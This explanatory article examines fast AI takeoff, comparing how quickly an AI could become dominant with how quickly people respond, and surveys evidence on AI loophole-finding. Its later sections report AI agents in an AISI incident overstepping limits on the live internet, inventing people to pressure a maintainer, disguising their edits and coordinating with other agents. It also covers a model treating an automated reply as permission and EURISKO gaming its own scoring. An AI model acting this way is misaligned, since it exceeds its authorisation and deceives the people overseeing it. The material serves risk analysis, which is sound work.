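# Fast takeoff: how quickly an AI would have to become dominant to avoid being stopped

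## The question and the terms it is asked in

Fast takeoff is the hypothesis that artificial intelligence (AI) could go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it in less than about a year. Researchers call this transition the takeoff, whatever its speed. The speed matters to AI safety because people can correct a system or switch it off only while they still have the power to do so. An AI that nobody regards as a threat could take control of the world only if it became unstoppable before people noticed the change and responded.

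Many disagreements about AI risk depend on how likely a fast takeoff is. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study, breaks opinions on AI risk into chains of reasoning. The optimists' chains include the claim that without a fast takeoff, society has time to observe, debate and respond to the early signs. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is more pessimistic, arguing that AI will require the world to make large decisions much faster than its institutions normally work, and that by default there will be no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error.

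### Transition time and response time

Both views compare two lengths of time. The transition time runs from the first sign that people could have noticed to the point at which nobody can stop the system any longer. The response time is what people need to notice the problem, trace it to its cause, decide what to do and carry out the decision. The AI escapes only if

transition time < noticing + tracing + deciding + acting.

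Both clocks start at the first noticeable sign, so a week in which everybody overlooks the sign counts against the people.

Suppose that an AI system starts copying itself onto rented servers, that the copies leave traces in its owner's billing records from day 0, and that nobody can stop the system after day 30. At one company, the staff take 2 days to notice the unusual bills, 3 to work out that the system is behind them, 1 to decide on a shutdown, and 4 to find and erase the copies. They finish on day 10. At a slower company, the same steps take 20, 25, 30, and 15 days, a total of 90, so the staff are still looking for the cause on day 30. Better monitoring alone would not have let them stop the system in time, because the last three steps take 70 days even if somebody notices the bills on day 0. But if the system had needed 120 days to get out of reach, the slower company would have stopped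 it too, working at the same pace.

Whether a takeoff is fast depends on how long people take to respond, so an estimate of how quickly AI will improve can't settle the question without an estimate of how quickly people will react. If people never notice, or notice and choose to do nothing, the system could still become dominant however slowly it improves.

The transition ends when the system holds what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* quotes his definition, which is a lead in technology and other areas "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A system with this advantage is dominant, meaning that humans can no longer remove it from power.

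Davidson, a researcher who has modelled the pace of AI progress, gives the comparison as one of his reasons for caring about takeoff speed. He asks how long before the point of no return people would get clear evidence of the danger. Other things equal, he argues, a faster takeoff leaves them less time to respond and means that fewer of them are paying attention. Such evidence is a warning shot, meaning a visible failure, short of catastrophe, that comes early enough to act on. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the policy research organisation RAND, warns that annual assessments will come too slowly to inform decisions if AI develops transformative capabilities in the late 2020s, and advises those who monitor AI progress to follow several leading indicators in real time.

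### Two definitions of takeoff speed

Loosely, AI takes off when its influence on the world grows from small to overwhelming. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, says that people seldom state how they would judge that this has happened. Most discussion since then has used one of two definitions, which measure different things.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) classifies takeoffs by how long it takes to get from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, an intellect radically beyond the human one. Katja Grace's reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, *Superintelligence 6*, lists his categories as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). He chose them with human responses in mind, since people can adapt over decades but must rely on existing preparations if they have only days. In a fast takeoff,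 he warned, "nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost", a line quoted in the blog summary *Superintelligence* (2020). Later writers use "fast" more loosely. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra describes the classic fast view as one in which AI becomes unfathomably superhuman within months, which Bostrom would have called moderate. The cut-off of about a year follows this looser usage.

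In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test of takeoff speed that doesn't require measuring intelligence. Under this test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. A takeoff that fails the test is fast, because the world would go from roughly ordinary growth to doubling every year with no stage in between.

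The word "slow" is misleading here. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, against roughly 3% in recent years. In the series that Davidson's report derives from historical data, the fastest doubling of world output took 15 years, from 1962 to 1977, and the latest took 19. Christiano's slow takeoff therefore has the world economy growing almost four times as fast as it ever has, and then faster still. Davidson expects that people would already be struggling to keep up at 20% annual growth. Cotra makes a similar point about technology. On the slow view as she describes it, the world goes from the first AI that can do all scientists' intellectual work to something out of science fiction within years. In her account, the people who really expect slow change are the sceptics, who expect no takeoff at all because they think automating research would speed it up modestly or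 merely keep it at its old pace.

Davidson also turned Christiano's test into a sliding scale by dividing each doubling time by the next. If output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2, then in 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. He calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. No ratio in his table, which goes back to 5000 BC, exceeds 2.7, though he notes an AI Impacts finding that the ratio may have passed 4 around the agricultural revolution. His best guess is that there will be a couple of ratios of 3 or 4 during takeoff, which would be abrupt compared with any growth since farming began.

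### Speed, continuity and impact

Fast progress need not be sudden, and a good deal of the debate has suffered from confusing the two. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* defines progress as discontinuous if it switches to a new mode of growth, so that a graph of AI's ability, or of the rate at which that ability rises, shows a step. Progress can be fast within a single mode of growth if the curve gets steep enough. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though each point on it is only slightly higher or lower than its neighbours.

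AI ability could grow very fast without any sudden jump. Suppose some measure of it doubles in twelve months, then in six, then in three, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. The first five doublings take just over 23 months. All the later ones, however many occur before growth reaches a physical limit, fit into the following three weeks or so. An organisation that needs 90 days to respond would be too late if it waited for the fifth doubling, or even the fourth, before starting.

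A continuous process does not necessarily give a useful warning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, made this point in a written exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He observed that an almost critical pile did exist before the first self-sustaining nuclear reactor ran in Chicago, but only an hour before. A precursor helps only if it appears early enough and someone can tell what it is a precursor of.

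Davidson's report distinguishes capabilities takeoff, the rate at which AI systems collectively approach and pass human intelligence, from impact takeoff, the time from AI having a significant effect on the world to its having a transformative one. For the economy, he defines "significant" as adding about $5 trillion a year to world output and "transformative" as a roughly tenfold rise in the growth rate. He mostly measures capabilities takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020, and "readily" means that firms could switch profitably and within a year if they prioritized it.

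Capabilities takeoff and impact takeoff can happen at different speeds, and either can be the faster one. Regulation, caution or a shortage of machinery might keep very capable AI out of most workplaces for decades, so that a fast capabilities takeoff produces a slow impact takeoff. In the economic model behind the report, an unlimited supply of thinking labour raises output only about fourfold if equipment and technology stay fixed. In Davidson's extreme case in the other direction, rules keep AI from having almost any economic effect until a system whose goals conflict with people's suddenly disempowers humanity. People watching growth figures would have no warning to respond to. Davidson concedes that economic measures lag behind capabilities and may move only long after dangerous abilities exist. Christiano's test is therefore a poor early warning, even if it works as a definition.

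### Origins of the debate and the main positions

The idea of a runaway takeoff goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, each generation would build a more capable successor. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) traces the idea from Good to Bostrom and treats the runaway as speculation. It interprets the data up to late 2025 as showing rapid but largely continuous progress, which is evidence against a sudden jump so far but not against progress that is still accelerating.

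In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether a single project could quickly get far ahead of the others and whether its AI could then take over the world. The exchange became known as the Foom debate, after a slang word for a sudden explosion of capability, and they later resumed it in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. In 2014 Bostrom's book gave the discussion its vocabulary. He expressed the growth of a system's intelligence as the effort going into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it, and concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though a slow one remained possible. In his review of the book, Hanson still found it implausible that one project would quickly match the capacity of the rest of the world.

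Today's positions fall into three rough groups. Yudkowsky expects an abrupt transition, with the world economy on its usual trend until it suddenly ends, and his colleague Nate Soares broadly agrees. So does Steven Byrnes, who in *Foom & Doom 1* predicts a sharp and local takeoff from a kind of AI that nobody has invented yet. Hanson and Christiano expect gradual change, spread widely across the economy, although Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah is also a gradualist. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who regard AI as a normal technology, go further and expect its effects to take decades to spread. Davidson and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, are somewhere between the two camps because they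 expect smooth but very fast progress.

The forecasts that carry numbers start and stop their clocks at different points:

| Forecast | Clock starts | Clock stops | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, as Astral Codex Ten summarises him | AI can do 20% of human jobs, by economic value | AI can do all of them | about 3 years |
| Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* | AI can do virtually any cognitive task | superintelligence | under 1 year, unless people choose to go slower |
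| AI Futures Project, as cited in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) | a model automates machine-learning engineering | a model surpasses human scientists in every field | 18 months at full speed |
| Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1* | the new kind of AI still seems irrelevant | superintelligence | 0 to 2 years |

A transition time runs from the first sign that people could have noticed to the moment the system becomes dominant, and none of these intervals covers that period. On Davidson's path the signs come early, because AI that can do a fifth of the world's paid work would be hard to miss. The warning might last longer than the year he allows for the final stretch. Byrnes measures from a system so unimpressive that hardly anyone is watching it, and he would not rule out that a single training run takes it to superintelligence, perhaps within the same week. If that happened, people might have days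 between the first sign worth noticing and losing the ability to respond, even if the work leading up to it had taken two years.

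## How capable a system must be to get round human rules

People restrict AI systems with many kinds of rules, including laws, contracts, access controls and the instructions a company gives its own software. To take control of the world, an AI would have to get round many of them, and it could often do so through loopholes. A loophole is an action that a rule permits or fails to catch, even though the action defeats the rule's purpose.

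"Smart enough to get round the rules" can mean four things, roughly from easiest to hardest. A system may be able to find a loophole, use one without anybody noticing, find new ones faster than people close the old ones, or survive the response once people catch it. A system that could survive any response would be dominant. The easier abilities only help a system become dominant, and using them may give people a warning they can act on.

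### Finding a loophole

Finding a loophole takes only ordinary human ability. Some air travellers book a flight with a stop in the city they want to reach and abandon the last leg, because the longer ticket costs less. Companies practise regulatory arbitrage, arranging their affairs so that the lightest rules apply, for instance by registering a ship in Panama. Volkswagen's engineers programmed cars to detect an emissions test and behave differently while it lasted, and the security technologist Bruce Schneier points out in *When AIs Start Hacking* (2021) that nobody caught them for years.

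Programs far less capable than a person can also find loopholes, without knowing that they are cheating, because a search that tries enough options will turn up some that score well for the wrong reason. Schneier describes a simulated footballer that learned to kick the ball out of play, since the goalkeeper then had to throw it in and leave the goal undefended. In another simulation, a program was meant to make a figure run to a distant finish line, but it made the figure tall enough to cross the line by falling over. A robot vacuum cleaner learned to avoid registering collisions by driving backwards, because it had no sensors on its back.

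Writing about AI and the law, Schneier points out that people never state a goal completely. They leave out exceptions and conditions that any other person would take for granted. An AI doesn't share that background, so it considers options that a person would dismiss without thinking, including some that defeat the purpose of the request. A human engineer could not have written the software Volkswagen used to pass emissions tests without knowing that it was a cheat, but an AI told to maximise performance and pass the test might arrive at the same design just by optimising. People might never find out, since they often can't tell how an AI reached its answer.

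Schneier expects the same to happen in tax and finance, where the rules already resemble a computer program. Such a search needs rules in a form a computer can process, a stated goal, and feedback on how well each attempt worked. In 2021 most human institutions were too ambiguous to provide all three, and he thought the ambiguity would protect them for a while.

Language models have since become able to read a vaguely worded law as it stands, so vagueness protects less than it did. But they have also absorbed a great deal of human context, and can often explain why an action would defeat a rule's purpose. Schneier's conclusion still holds, because it requires only that the AI's goal leave out the rule's purpose, as a company's profit figure does. An AI with such a goal could understand the purpose of a law and still exploit its loopholes, as many tax lawyers do.

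### Tests on tax law, regulations and contracts

*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested how well language models find loopholes in real law. It used 36 known American tax schemes, most of them from a public list kept by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The public sources deliberately leave out the details, so an expert needed at least nine hours to reconstruct and check each scheme. The researchers gave two models the relevant passages of law, the taxpayer's circumstances and the goal, and asked for a complete scheme. An expert judged that OpenAI's o1-preview produced a working scheme in 11 of the 36 cases and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 7.

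One of o1-preview's tax schemes appears to be new. A taxpayer and other investors hold a pair of offsetting bets through a shared fund. The fund sells the losing bet while the taxpayer owns the largest share. The other investors then put in more money, which shrinks the taxpayer's share, and the fund sells the winning bet. The taxpayer ends up with most of the loss, which reduces their tax bill, and little of the gain.

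The models were much worse at recognising schemes that would fail. When the researchers changed one step in each scheme so that it could not work, three newer models still classified between 12 and 20 of the 36 broken schemes as viable. An expert would have rejected all of them. A system that can't tell a working loophole from a broken one needs somebody to check its ideas, or has to try them in the real world, where failed attempts may attract attention. The test was also easier than real tax planning in one respect, because the researchers had picked out the relevant passages from hundreds of thousands of pages. But the two models that wrote the schemes date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

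Other studies ran into similar trouble. In *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025), GPT-4o detected a known inconsistency in the US tax code with only one of three prompting methods. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) simulated what taxpayers could do under a formal version of the law. This exposed loopholes in one worked example, but the method was hard to apply more widely because language models weren't good enough at translating legal text into formal rules.

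A model is better at getting round rules when it can practise. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built 72 simulated rule systems, of which 32 reproduce real rules as they stood before somebody closed a documented loophole. One of these is an airline's contract with its passengers. The researchers showed a model the rules and the scoring system without telling it to look for loopholes. The model wrote plans, a second model simulated what each plan would achieve, and training pushed the first model towards plans that scored well. Whenever an exploit worked, the program added a patch, which is a change to a rule, a system or its training that closes a known loophole. The researchers then checked how many of the real historical fixes matched a loophole the model had found.

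They compared this training with three searches that left the same model unchanged:

| How the model searched | Share of the real loopholes it found | Share of its strategies that matched a real loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the score | 61% | 91% |
| Many attempts in one pass, without feedback | 54% | 84% |
| Combining and mutating earlier strategies | 53% | 79% |
| Repeated prompting with the patches in view | 43% | 79% |

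Training helped, but the untrained model could already find more than half of the loopholes with enough attempts. It may have read about some of them, since the cases came from news reports, forums and policy documents. The researchers planted the loopholes in the other 40 rule systems, so memory of real cases would have helped less there. The trained model found about 52% of the planted loopholes, no more than the best of the other searches. But a model trained only on the real regulations found over 15 percentage points more at its best, which suggests that it had learned something general about finding loopholes.

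None of this required a large model. The main model had 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and one with 4 billion still found 52% of the real loopholes after the same training. For the airline contract, a single plan exploited gaps that nine of ten later amendments closed. The simulation leaves out much of how institutions work, and another language model judged whether a plan matched a historical fix, although it agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 pairs. Even allowing for large errors, models far weaker than the best ones of 2026 can find loopholes in written rules.

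### Using a loophole unnoticed

A legal loophole is easier to hide than a crime, because the person who uses it may have broken no law. Tax schemes often fall between the two. Blair-Stanek and colleagues explain that many have a reasonable enough basis to avoid penalties but would fail in court, so they save money only as long as nobody audits the taxpayer.

Language models' usual safeguards catch little of this. Liu and colleagues found that models often refused when asked outright to identify loopholes, but almost never when asked to get the best score under the rules. When asked to review the loopholes found in training, models flagged only 37% as exploitative, so an overseer relying on their judgement would have missed most of them.

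Hacking leaves more traces, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published a detailed case. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran hacking challenges 122 times in July 2026 with seven models working as agents, meaning that they pursued the task on their own over many steps. The target was a simulated network, but the agents had a real internet connection for downloading tools, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from helping with cyberattacks.

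In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, both in a single run out of its 35. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer refused to approve the code.

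The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed it on the morning of 28 July, when general monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. The agents had gone unnoticed for up to three days at an organisation that specialises in watching AI models, although it had not set up monitoring for this purpose. AISI found no resulting harm, and it couldn't establish how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

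The maintainer's refusal is only partly reassuring. People enforce many rules, and a system that can persuade one of them doesn't need a loophole. AISI reports that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably have stopped a more capable agent. An agent can also approach many people and needs only one to agree. If each person had a 2% chance of giving in, independently of the others, an agent that tried 50 people would have a 64% chance of persuading at least one. But each failed attempt also gives someone a chance to report it.

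### Finding loopholes faster than people close them

How capable a system must be to stay ahead of rule-makers depends largely on how quickly they close loopholes. If it finds ten usable loopholes a year and the authorities close three, 35 are open after five years, even if every fix works. Schneier doubts that the IRS could cope with dozens of newly discovered tax loopholes, let alone thousands.

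US drug patent law shows how slowly lawmakers can close loopholes. In 2003, Congress closed one that drug makers had used to delay cheaper competitors. The Supreme Court exposed another to legal challenge in 2013, and bills against further methods of delay had still not passed in 2026. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, a single training run led to patches for all of these, in roughly the same order. A system that can find loopholes at all can probably outpace lawmakers who need a decade to close each one, and it may find that easier than hiding. Organisations that fix their software within days are harder to outpace.

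Defenders can also use AI to search for loopholes. Schneier thinks AI will favour them in the long run, because they can test a tax law or a program before it is put into use. He worries most about the period before then, when all the old rules are still in force and nobody has searched them this way. It is less certain that repeated patching could ever remove every exploitable gap from a rule.

### Surviving the response

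There is much less evidence that current systems could survive once people start working against them. The most impressive hacking results come from tests in which nobody responded to the attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built with strong defences and no deliberate way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through. GPT-6.2 Astra got through in all 12 attempts, with a median time of about 15 hours and a median cost of $168. The older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, with a median time of 42.6 hours.

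Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no security staff and no incident response, human or AI. A fault in the test also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautions that the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team. AISI made a similar point about its earlier simulated networks, which had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

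In the July incident, AISI stopped the agents within an hour of the alert by ending every run and isolating the machines. The agents were running on AISI's own computers and had not tried to break out of the sandbox, the sealed-off environment that separated them from its other systems. But one agent had left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and materials, and later agents found and used them. Ending a single run would not have removed what the agent had left behind, so AISI had to work with GitHub, the site that hosted it, to take it down.

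### How much an advantage in intelligence is worth

An AI might need far more than intelligence to survive a determined human effort to stop it. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that people owe most of their power to the societies they live in. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the oceans. Even within one society, intelligence seems to give people surprisingly little advantage. Grace cites a rough estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

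She adds that an AI would be competing against people who have their own AI tools. Those people would also start with money, allies, legal rights and one another's trust, all of which an AI might lack. And companies already pursue their own goals with abilities beyond those of any individual, yet they have not taken over the world.

Grace herself gives part of the reply. She guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and coordinating with one another, and that they could probably take over if their combined ability matched that of a million human civilisations. Much therefore depends on how many copies are running and what they are working on. She also expects AI agents to keep a substantial advantage over people with AI tools in rapidly changing strategic situations, which would include an attempt to stop an AI that was resisting.

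Her comparison with companies supports the objection only in part. Companies regularly find loopholes and often stay ahead of the authorities, but they can't survive a government that is determined to shut them down. Getting round a rule takes only one gap that its makers missed, not more power than they have. The authorities' power and AI tools help them only after they have noticed that something is wrong and begun to act.

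A modest advantage can also turn failure into success when a task has a fixed threshold. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports on hacking tests at several levels of difficulty. The success rate on Hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, and neither model solved any in the top tier. Yet on Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished. Nobody could have predicted that jump from the average scores. Grace's objection is persuasive against the idea that one slightly superhuman system could openly defeat a prepared society, but it is weaker when the society does not yet know that it is in a contest.

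### Being able to break a rule and being disposed to

A system may be able to break a rule but never do it. Its ability is what it can achieve when someone sets it the task or pushes it hard, while its disposition is how often it breaks the rule without being told to. Blair-Stanek and colleagues asked for tax schemes, so they measured ability, not whether a model would cheat on taxes unprompted.

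Models differ widely in how readily they break rules. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models act as purchasing assistants under a regulation that conflicted with what users wanted. Under identical conditions, the most and least compliant models were 46 percentage points apart, and a model's scores on standard benchmarks did not predict how compliant it would be. Stating the penalty could reduce compliance, because some models then considered whether breaking the law might be worth the penalty.

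In September 2026 AISI published a test of what models tend to do, which drew on earlier incidents, including break-ins by AI agents at real organisations. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI gave three OpenAI models a security task in a fully simulated environment, again with the cyber filters off. GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack on outside software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

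GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. It may also have picked up signs that the environment was simulated, which AISI considers the main limitation of the results. The gap between the models could partly reflect ability, since these percentages count only successful attacks. But AISI also saw more unauthorised activity of other kinds from Astra.

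OpenAI's own tests suggest the opposite. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra set off about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a second-hand account, describes an OpenAI test of whether models overstep their limits when a task is difficult or impossible, with rates of 48.2% for Sol and 0.0% for Astra. These results can all be correct, because the tests used different tasks and safeguards, and a model that behaves well in ordinary office work may still break rules in a hacking exercise.

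The agents in the July incident apparently broke rules to finish the job. AISI attributes their behaviour to persistence on a hard task. In some runs a faulty prompt led them to believe that no legitimate solution existed, but they also broke rules in some runs where they had everything they needed. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish in a way that nobody wanted. A system with no ambition to rule the world can therefore start getting round rules if doing so makes its task easier.

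How much warning people get depends on whether an AI system becomes disposed to break rules before or after it is able to get away with it. In the agents seen in July, the disposition came first, and AISI got a warning that did no known harm. If a system could already survive being caught when it first broke a rule, people would learn of the danger too late to act on it.

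## How rules are revised after a loophole is found

People usually close a loophole only after a person or program has used it to do something the rule permits but was not meant to allow. Somebody then has to notice the exploit, trace it to the gap that made it possible, decide on a new rule and apply it. These are the same steps as in any other response, and they determine how long each revision takes. Whoever profited from the old loophole can then look for another one under the new rule, and the cycle starts again.

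Better drafting would shorten this process but not end it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the goals that designers give an AI with contracts between people, which economists have long regarded as unavoidably incomplete. Nobody can foresee every situation, writing down even the foreseeable ones takes too much work, and some things are impossible to check. Even a contract that looks complete, such as one to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, leaves things out. The buyer doesn't intend to pay for rotten peas, and neither side expects a delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop. The goals of AI systems have gaps for similar reasons.

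### The nearest unblocked strategy

A new rule often leads to a new exploit that closely resembles the old one. Alignment researchers call this exploit the nearest unblocked strategy, meaning the option most like the forbidden one among those the rule does not cover. Suppose designers tell an AI to make people happy, and it plans to give everyone heroin. They then add a penalty for administering heroin. If the system still ranks plans by the happiness they produce, it will probably choose another drug, because the substitute scores well for the same reason heroin did.

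Let U(x) be the value that the system assigns to an option x, and P(x) the penalty that the patch adds to it. The system picks the option with the highest

U(x) − P(x).

Take three options, with a patch that puts a penalty of 100 on the worst of them:

| Option | U(x) | P(x) | U(x) − P(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The banned action | 10 | 100 | −90 |
| A near copy of it | 9.8 | 0 | 9.8 |
| What the designers intended | 6 | 0 | 6 |

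The system switches to the near copy, which is worth only 0.2 less than the banned option. Raising the penalty to a million would change nothing, because the penalty doesn't apply to the near copy. To get the intended behaviour, which is worth 6, the designers must reduce the value of the near copy by more than 3.8 and bring every other option worth more than 6 below that value. If there are 40 such options and each patch covers one, they need 40 patches.

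A vaguer penalty can work better. Suppose it takes 6 points off the banned action and anything resembling it, and accidentally takes 1 point off the intended action. The banned action then scores 4, its imitation 3.8, and the intended action 5, which the system therefore chooses. But if the accidental penalty were 3, the intended action would score only 3 and the banned one would win again. Such a penalty works only if it lowers the scores of the banned action and its imitations much more than that of the intended action.

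A patch can also seem to work because the system hasn't found a similar loophole or can't yet exploit it. A more capable successor with the same goal may find and exploit it, so a successful test on today's system doesn't show that the patch will work on the next one.

The problem arises only under three conditions. First, the system must choose actions for their results, or run some other search that turns to a similar solution when the first is blocked. A program that only follows a fixed routine doesn't look for substitutes. Second, the setting must be too complicated for anyone to list all the alternatives. If noughts and crosses banned playing in the centre, anyone could check the eight other squares and see that none is a near copy of it. Third, the system must lack an exact definition of what people want. Chess has far too many positions to list, but its rules define checkmate exactly,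 so programmers don't have to keep patching a chess program to make it play to win.

An AI agent working in the real world will often meet all three conditions. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the boundary between poisonous and harmless molecules is extremely complicated, and most words in human rules are at least as hard to define. People behave similarly, following the letter of a law and ignoring its purpose when they expect no punishment for doing so.

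### EURISKO and the Traveller tournaments

Douglas Lenat, an assistant professor at Stanford University, built EURISKO, a program that learned rules of thumb from experiments and used them to guide further experiments. In 1981 he set it to design fleets for Traveller, a science-fiction war game with an annual national tournament. Each player had a budget of a trillion credits, and the rules on cost, armour, weapons and combat ran to more than 100 pages. The designers had modelled the game on a computer and concluded that the best fleet was about 20 enormous ships. Most players in 1981 entered similar fleets.

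EURISKO started from a fleet of that kind, altered it, simulated battles between the old and new versions, and learned from the winner. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports about 10,000 battles in total. The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical match, the opponent sank 50 of EURISKO's ships in four exchanges of fire but had only one of its own left. EURISKO also had a tiny, unarmed ship that was too agile for ordinary enemies to hit. If a battle went badly, this ship could hold the front line alone while the others withdrew for repairs before the battle began again.

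Much of the design exploited differences between the rules and real combat. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, such as from 370 people to 100. EURISKO therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board, so the first hit still left enough people to run the ship.

After EURISKO won in 1981, the organisers changed the rules. They prohibited repairs, which made the unhittable ship almost worthless, and they slowed down a manoeuvre in which damaged warships swapped places with fresh ones at the rear. But Lenat judged that the changes created more loopholes than they removed. One new trick was a ship that sank itself once it was damaged, so that it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility. EURISKO won again in 1982 with a main ship that was almost the opposite of the old one, very fast and with no armour.

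The organisers had announced the final rules only about a week before the tournament. Lenat told Johnson that in the first year, a week would have been too short for EURISKO to find a winning design. By 1982, though, the program had learned general lessons, such as that the best design was usually nearly, but not quite, extreme. The new rules outlawed many of its old designs, but most of these lessons still applied, so the second search could be much quicker than the first.

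Most of this evidence comes from the program's inventor, Lenat, who also helped it win. He checked the results after every 12 hours or so of running, threw out bad rules of thumb, and gave himself about 60% of the credit for the victory. The runner-up in 1981 also found the gaps and had a similar, less extreme fleet. Loopholes are unusually easy to find in a war game, because the rules are complete and a simulator can test each idea in minutes. The case is good evidence that a patch can fail this way, but weak evidence about how often that happens elsewhere.

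The organisers never found rules that stopped EURISKO. Lenat told Johnson that they said they would discontinue the tournaments if the program entered and won in 1983, so he withdrew it. This worked because the organisers controlled the tournaments and Lenat agreed to stop.

EURISKO found a loophole in its own workings, too. The program scored each rule of thumb partly on how useful its discoveries were. One new rule reached almost the maximum score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. This sort of cheating was hard to prevent because the rules of thumb could change any part of the program, including the safeguards. Lenat finally set aside a small section of code that the rest of the program couldn't modify. This removed the access that such tricks relied on, so he didn't need to list every way of cheating. A restriction on access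 avoids the problem of near copies as long as the barrier holds.

### How long revision takes in tax and software

The German authorities took at least a decade to stop a tax scheme known as cum-ex. A German company withholds tax from a dividend before paying it out, and some shareholders can claim that tax back. Banks and investors traded shares near the dividend date so that two parties could reclaim a tax that the company had withheld only once. Bloomberg Tax's *Cum-Ex an Introduction to the 55 Billion Euro Heist* dates the schemes in Germany from 2002 and their peak from 2007 to 2012, when the law forbade them. They may be older. In an Oxford working paper, Casi, Gavrilova and colleagues cite evidence that such trades were already popular in the 1990s.

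An earlier patch had failed. According to a Reuters report in the Financial Tribune, this change in the law was conceived in 1997 and passed in 2007, and the finance ministry had accepted a banking industry plan that opened another loophole. According to the same report in Customs Today, the idea came from Deutsche Bank's tax department, which proposed an extra levy to make up for the lost tax, with an exception for foreign banks and clients. The busiest years of the trades came after this patch.

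Cum-ex may never have been a loophole in the strict sense. According to the consulting firm Guidehouse, a German court later held that the trades had always been illegal and that the participants should have known it. If so, Germany took a decade to stop a fraud, much of which its tax authorities could not detect.

A related scheme, cum-cum, continued after the ban. A foreign owner lends shares to a German institution just before the dividend date, the institution claims a tax refund, and the two share the profit. The tax researcher Christoph Spengel, who had warned about these trades in 2016, told the broadcaster DW that a change in the law had raised their transaction costs, but little seemed to have changed. In the terms of the formula, the penalty added by the law was too small to make the trade less attractive than the alternatives. Cum-cum seems to be about as old as cum-ex, so banks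 did not invent it to get round the ban but already had it as a profitable alternative when the ban took effect.

Software makers work much faster than legislatures, but attackers have become faster still. In 2018, attackers started exploiting a flaw an average of 63 days after its patch was released, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. By 2024, the average was one day before the patch. For 2025, Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates that it was seven days before.

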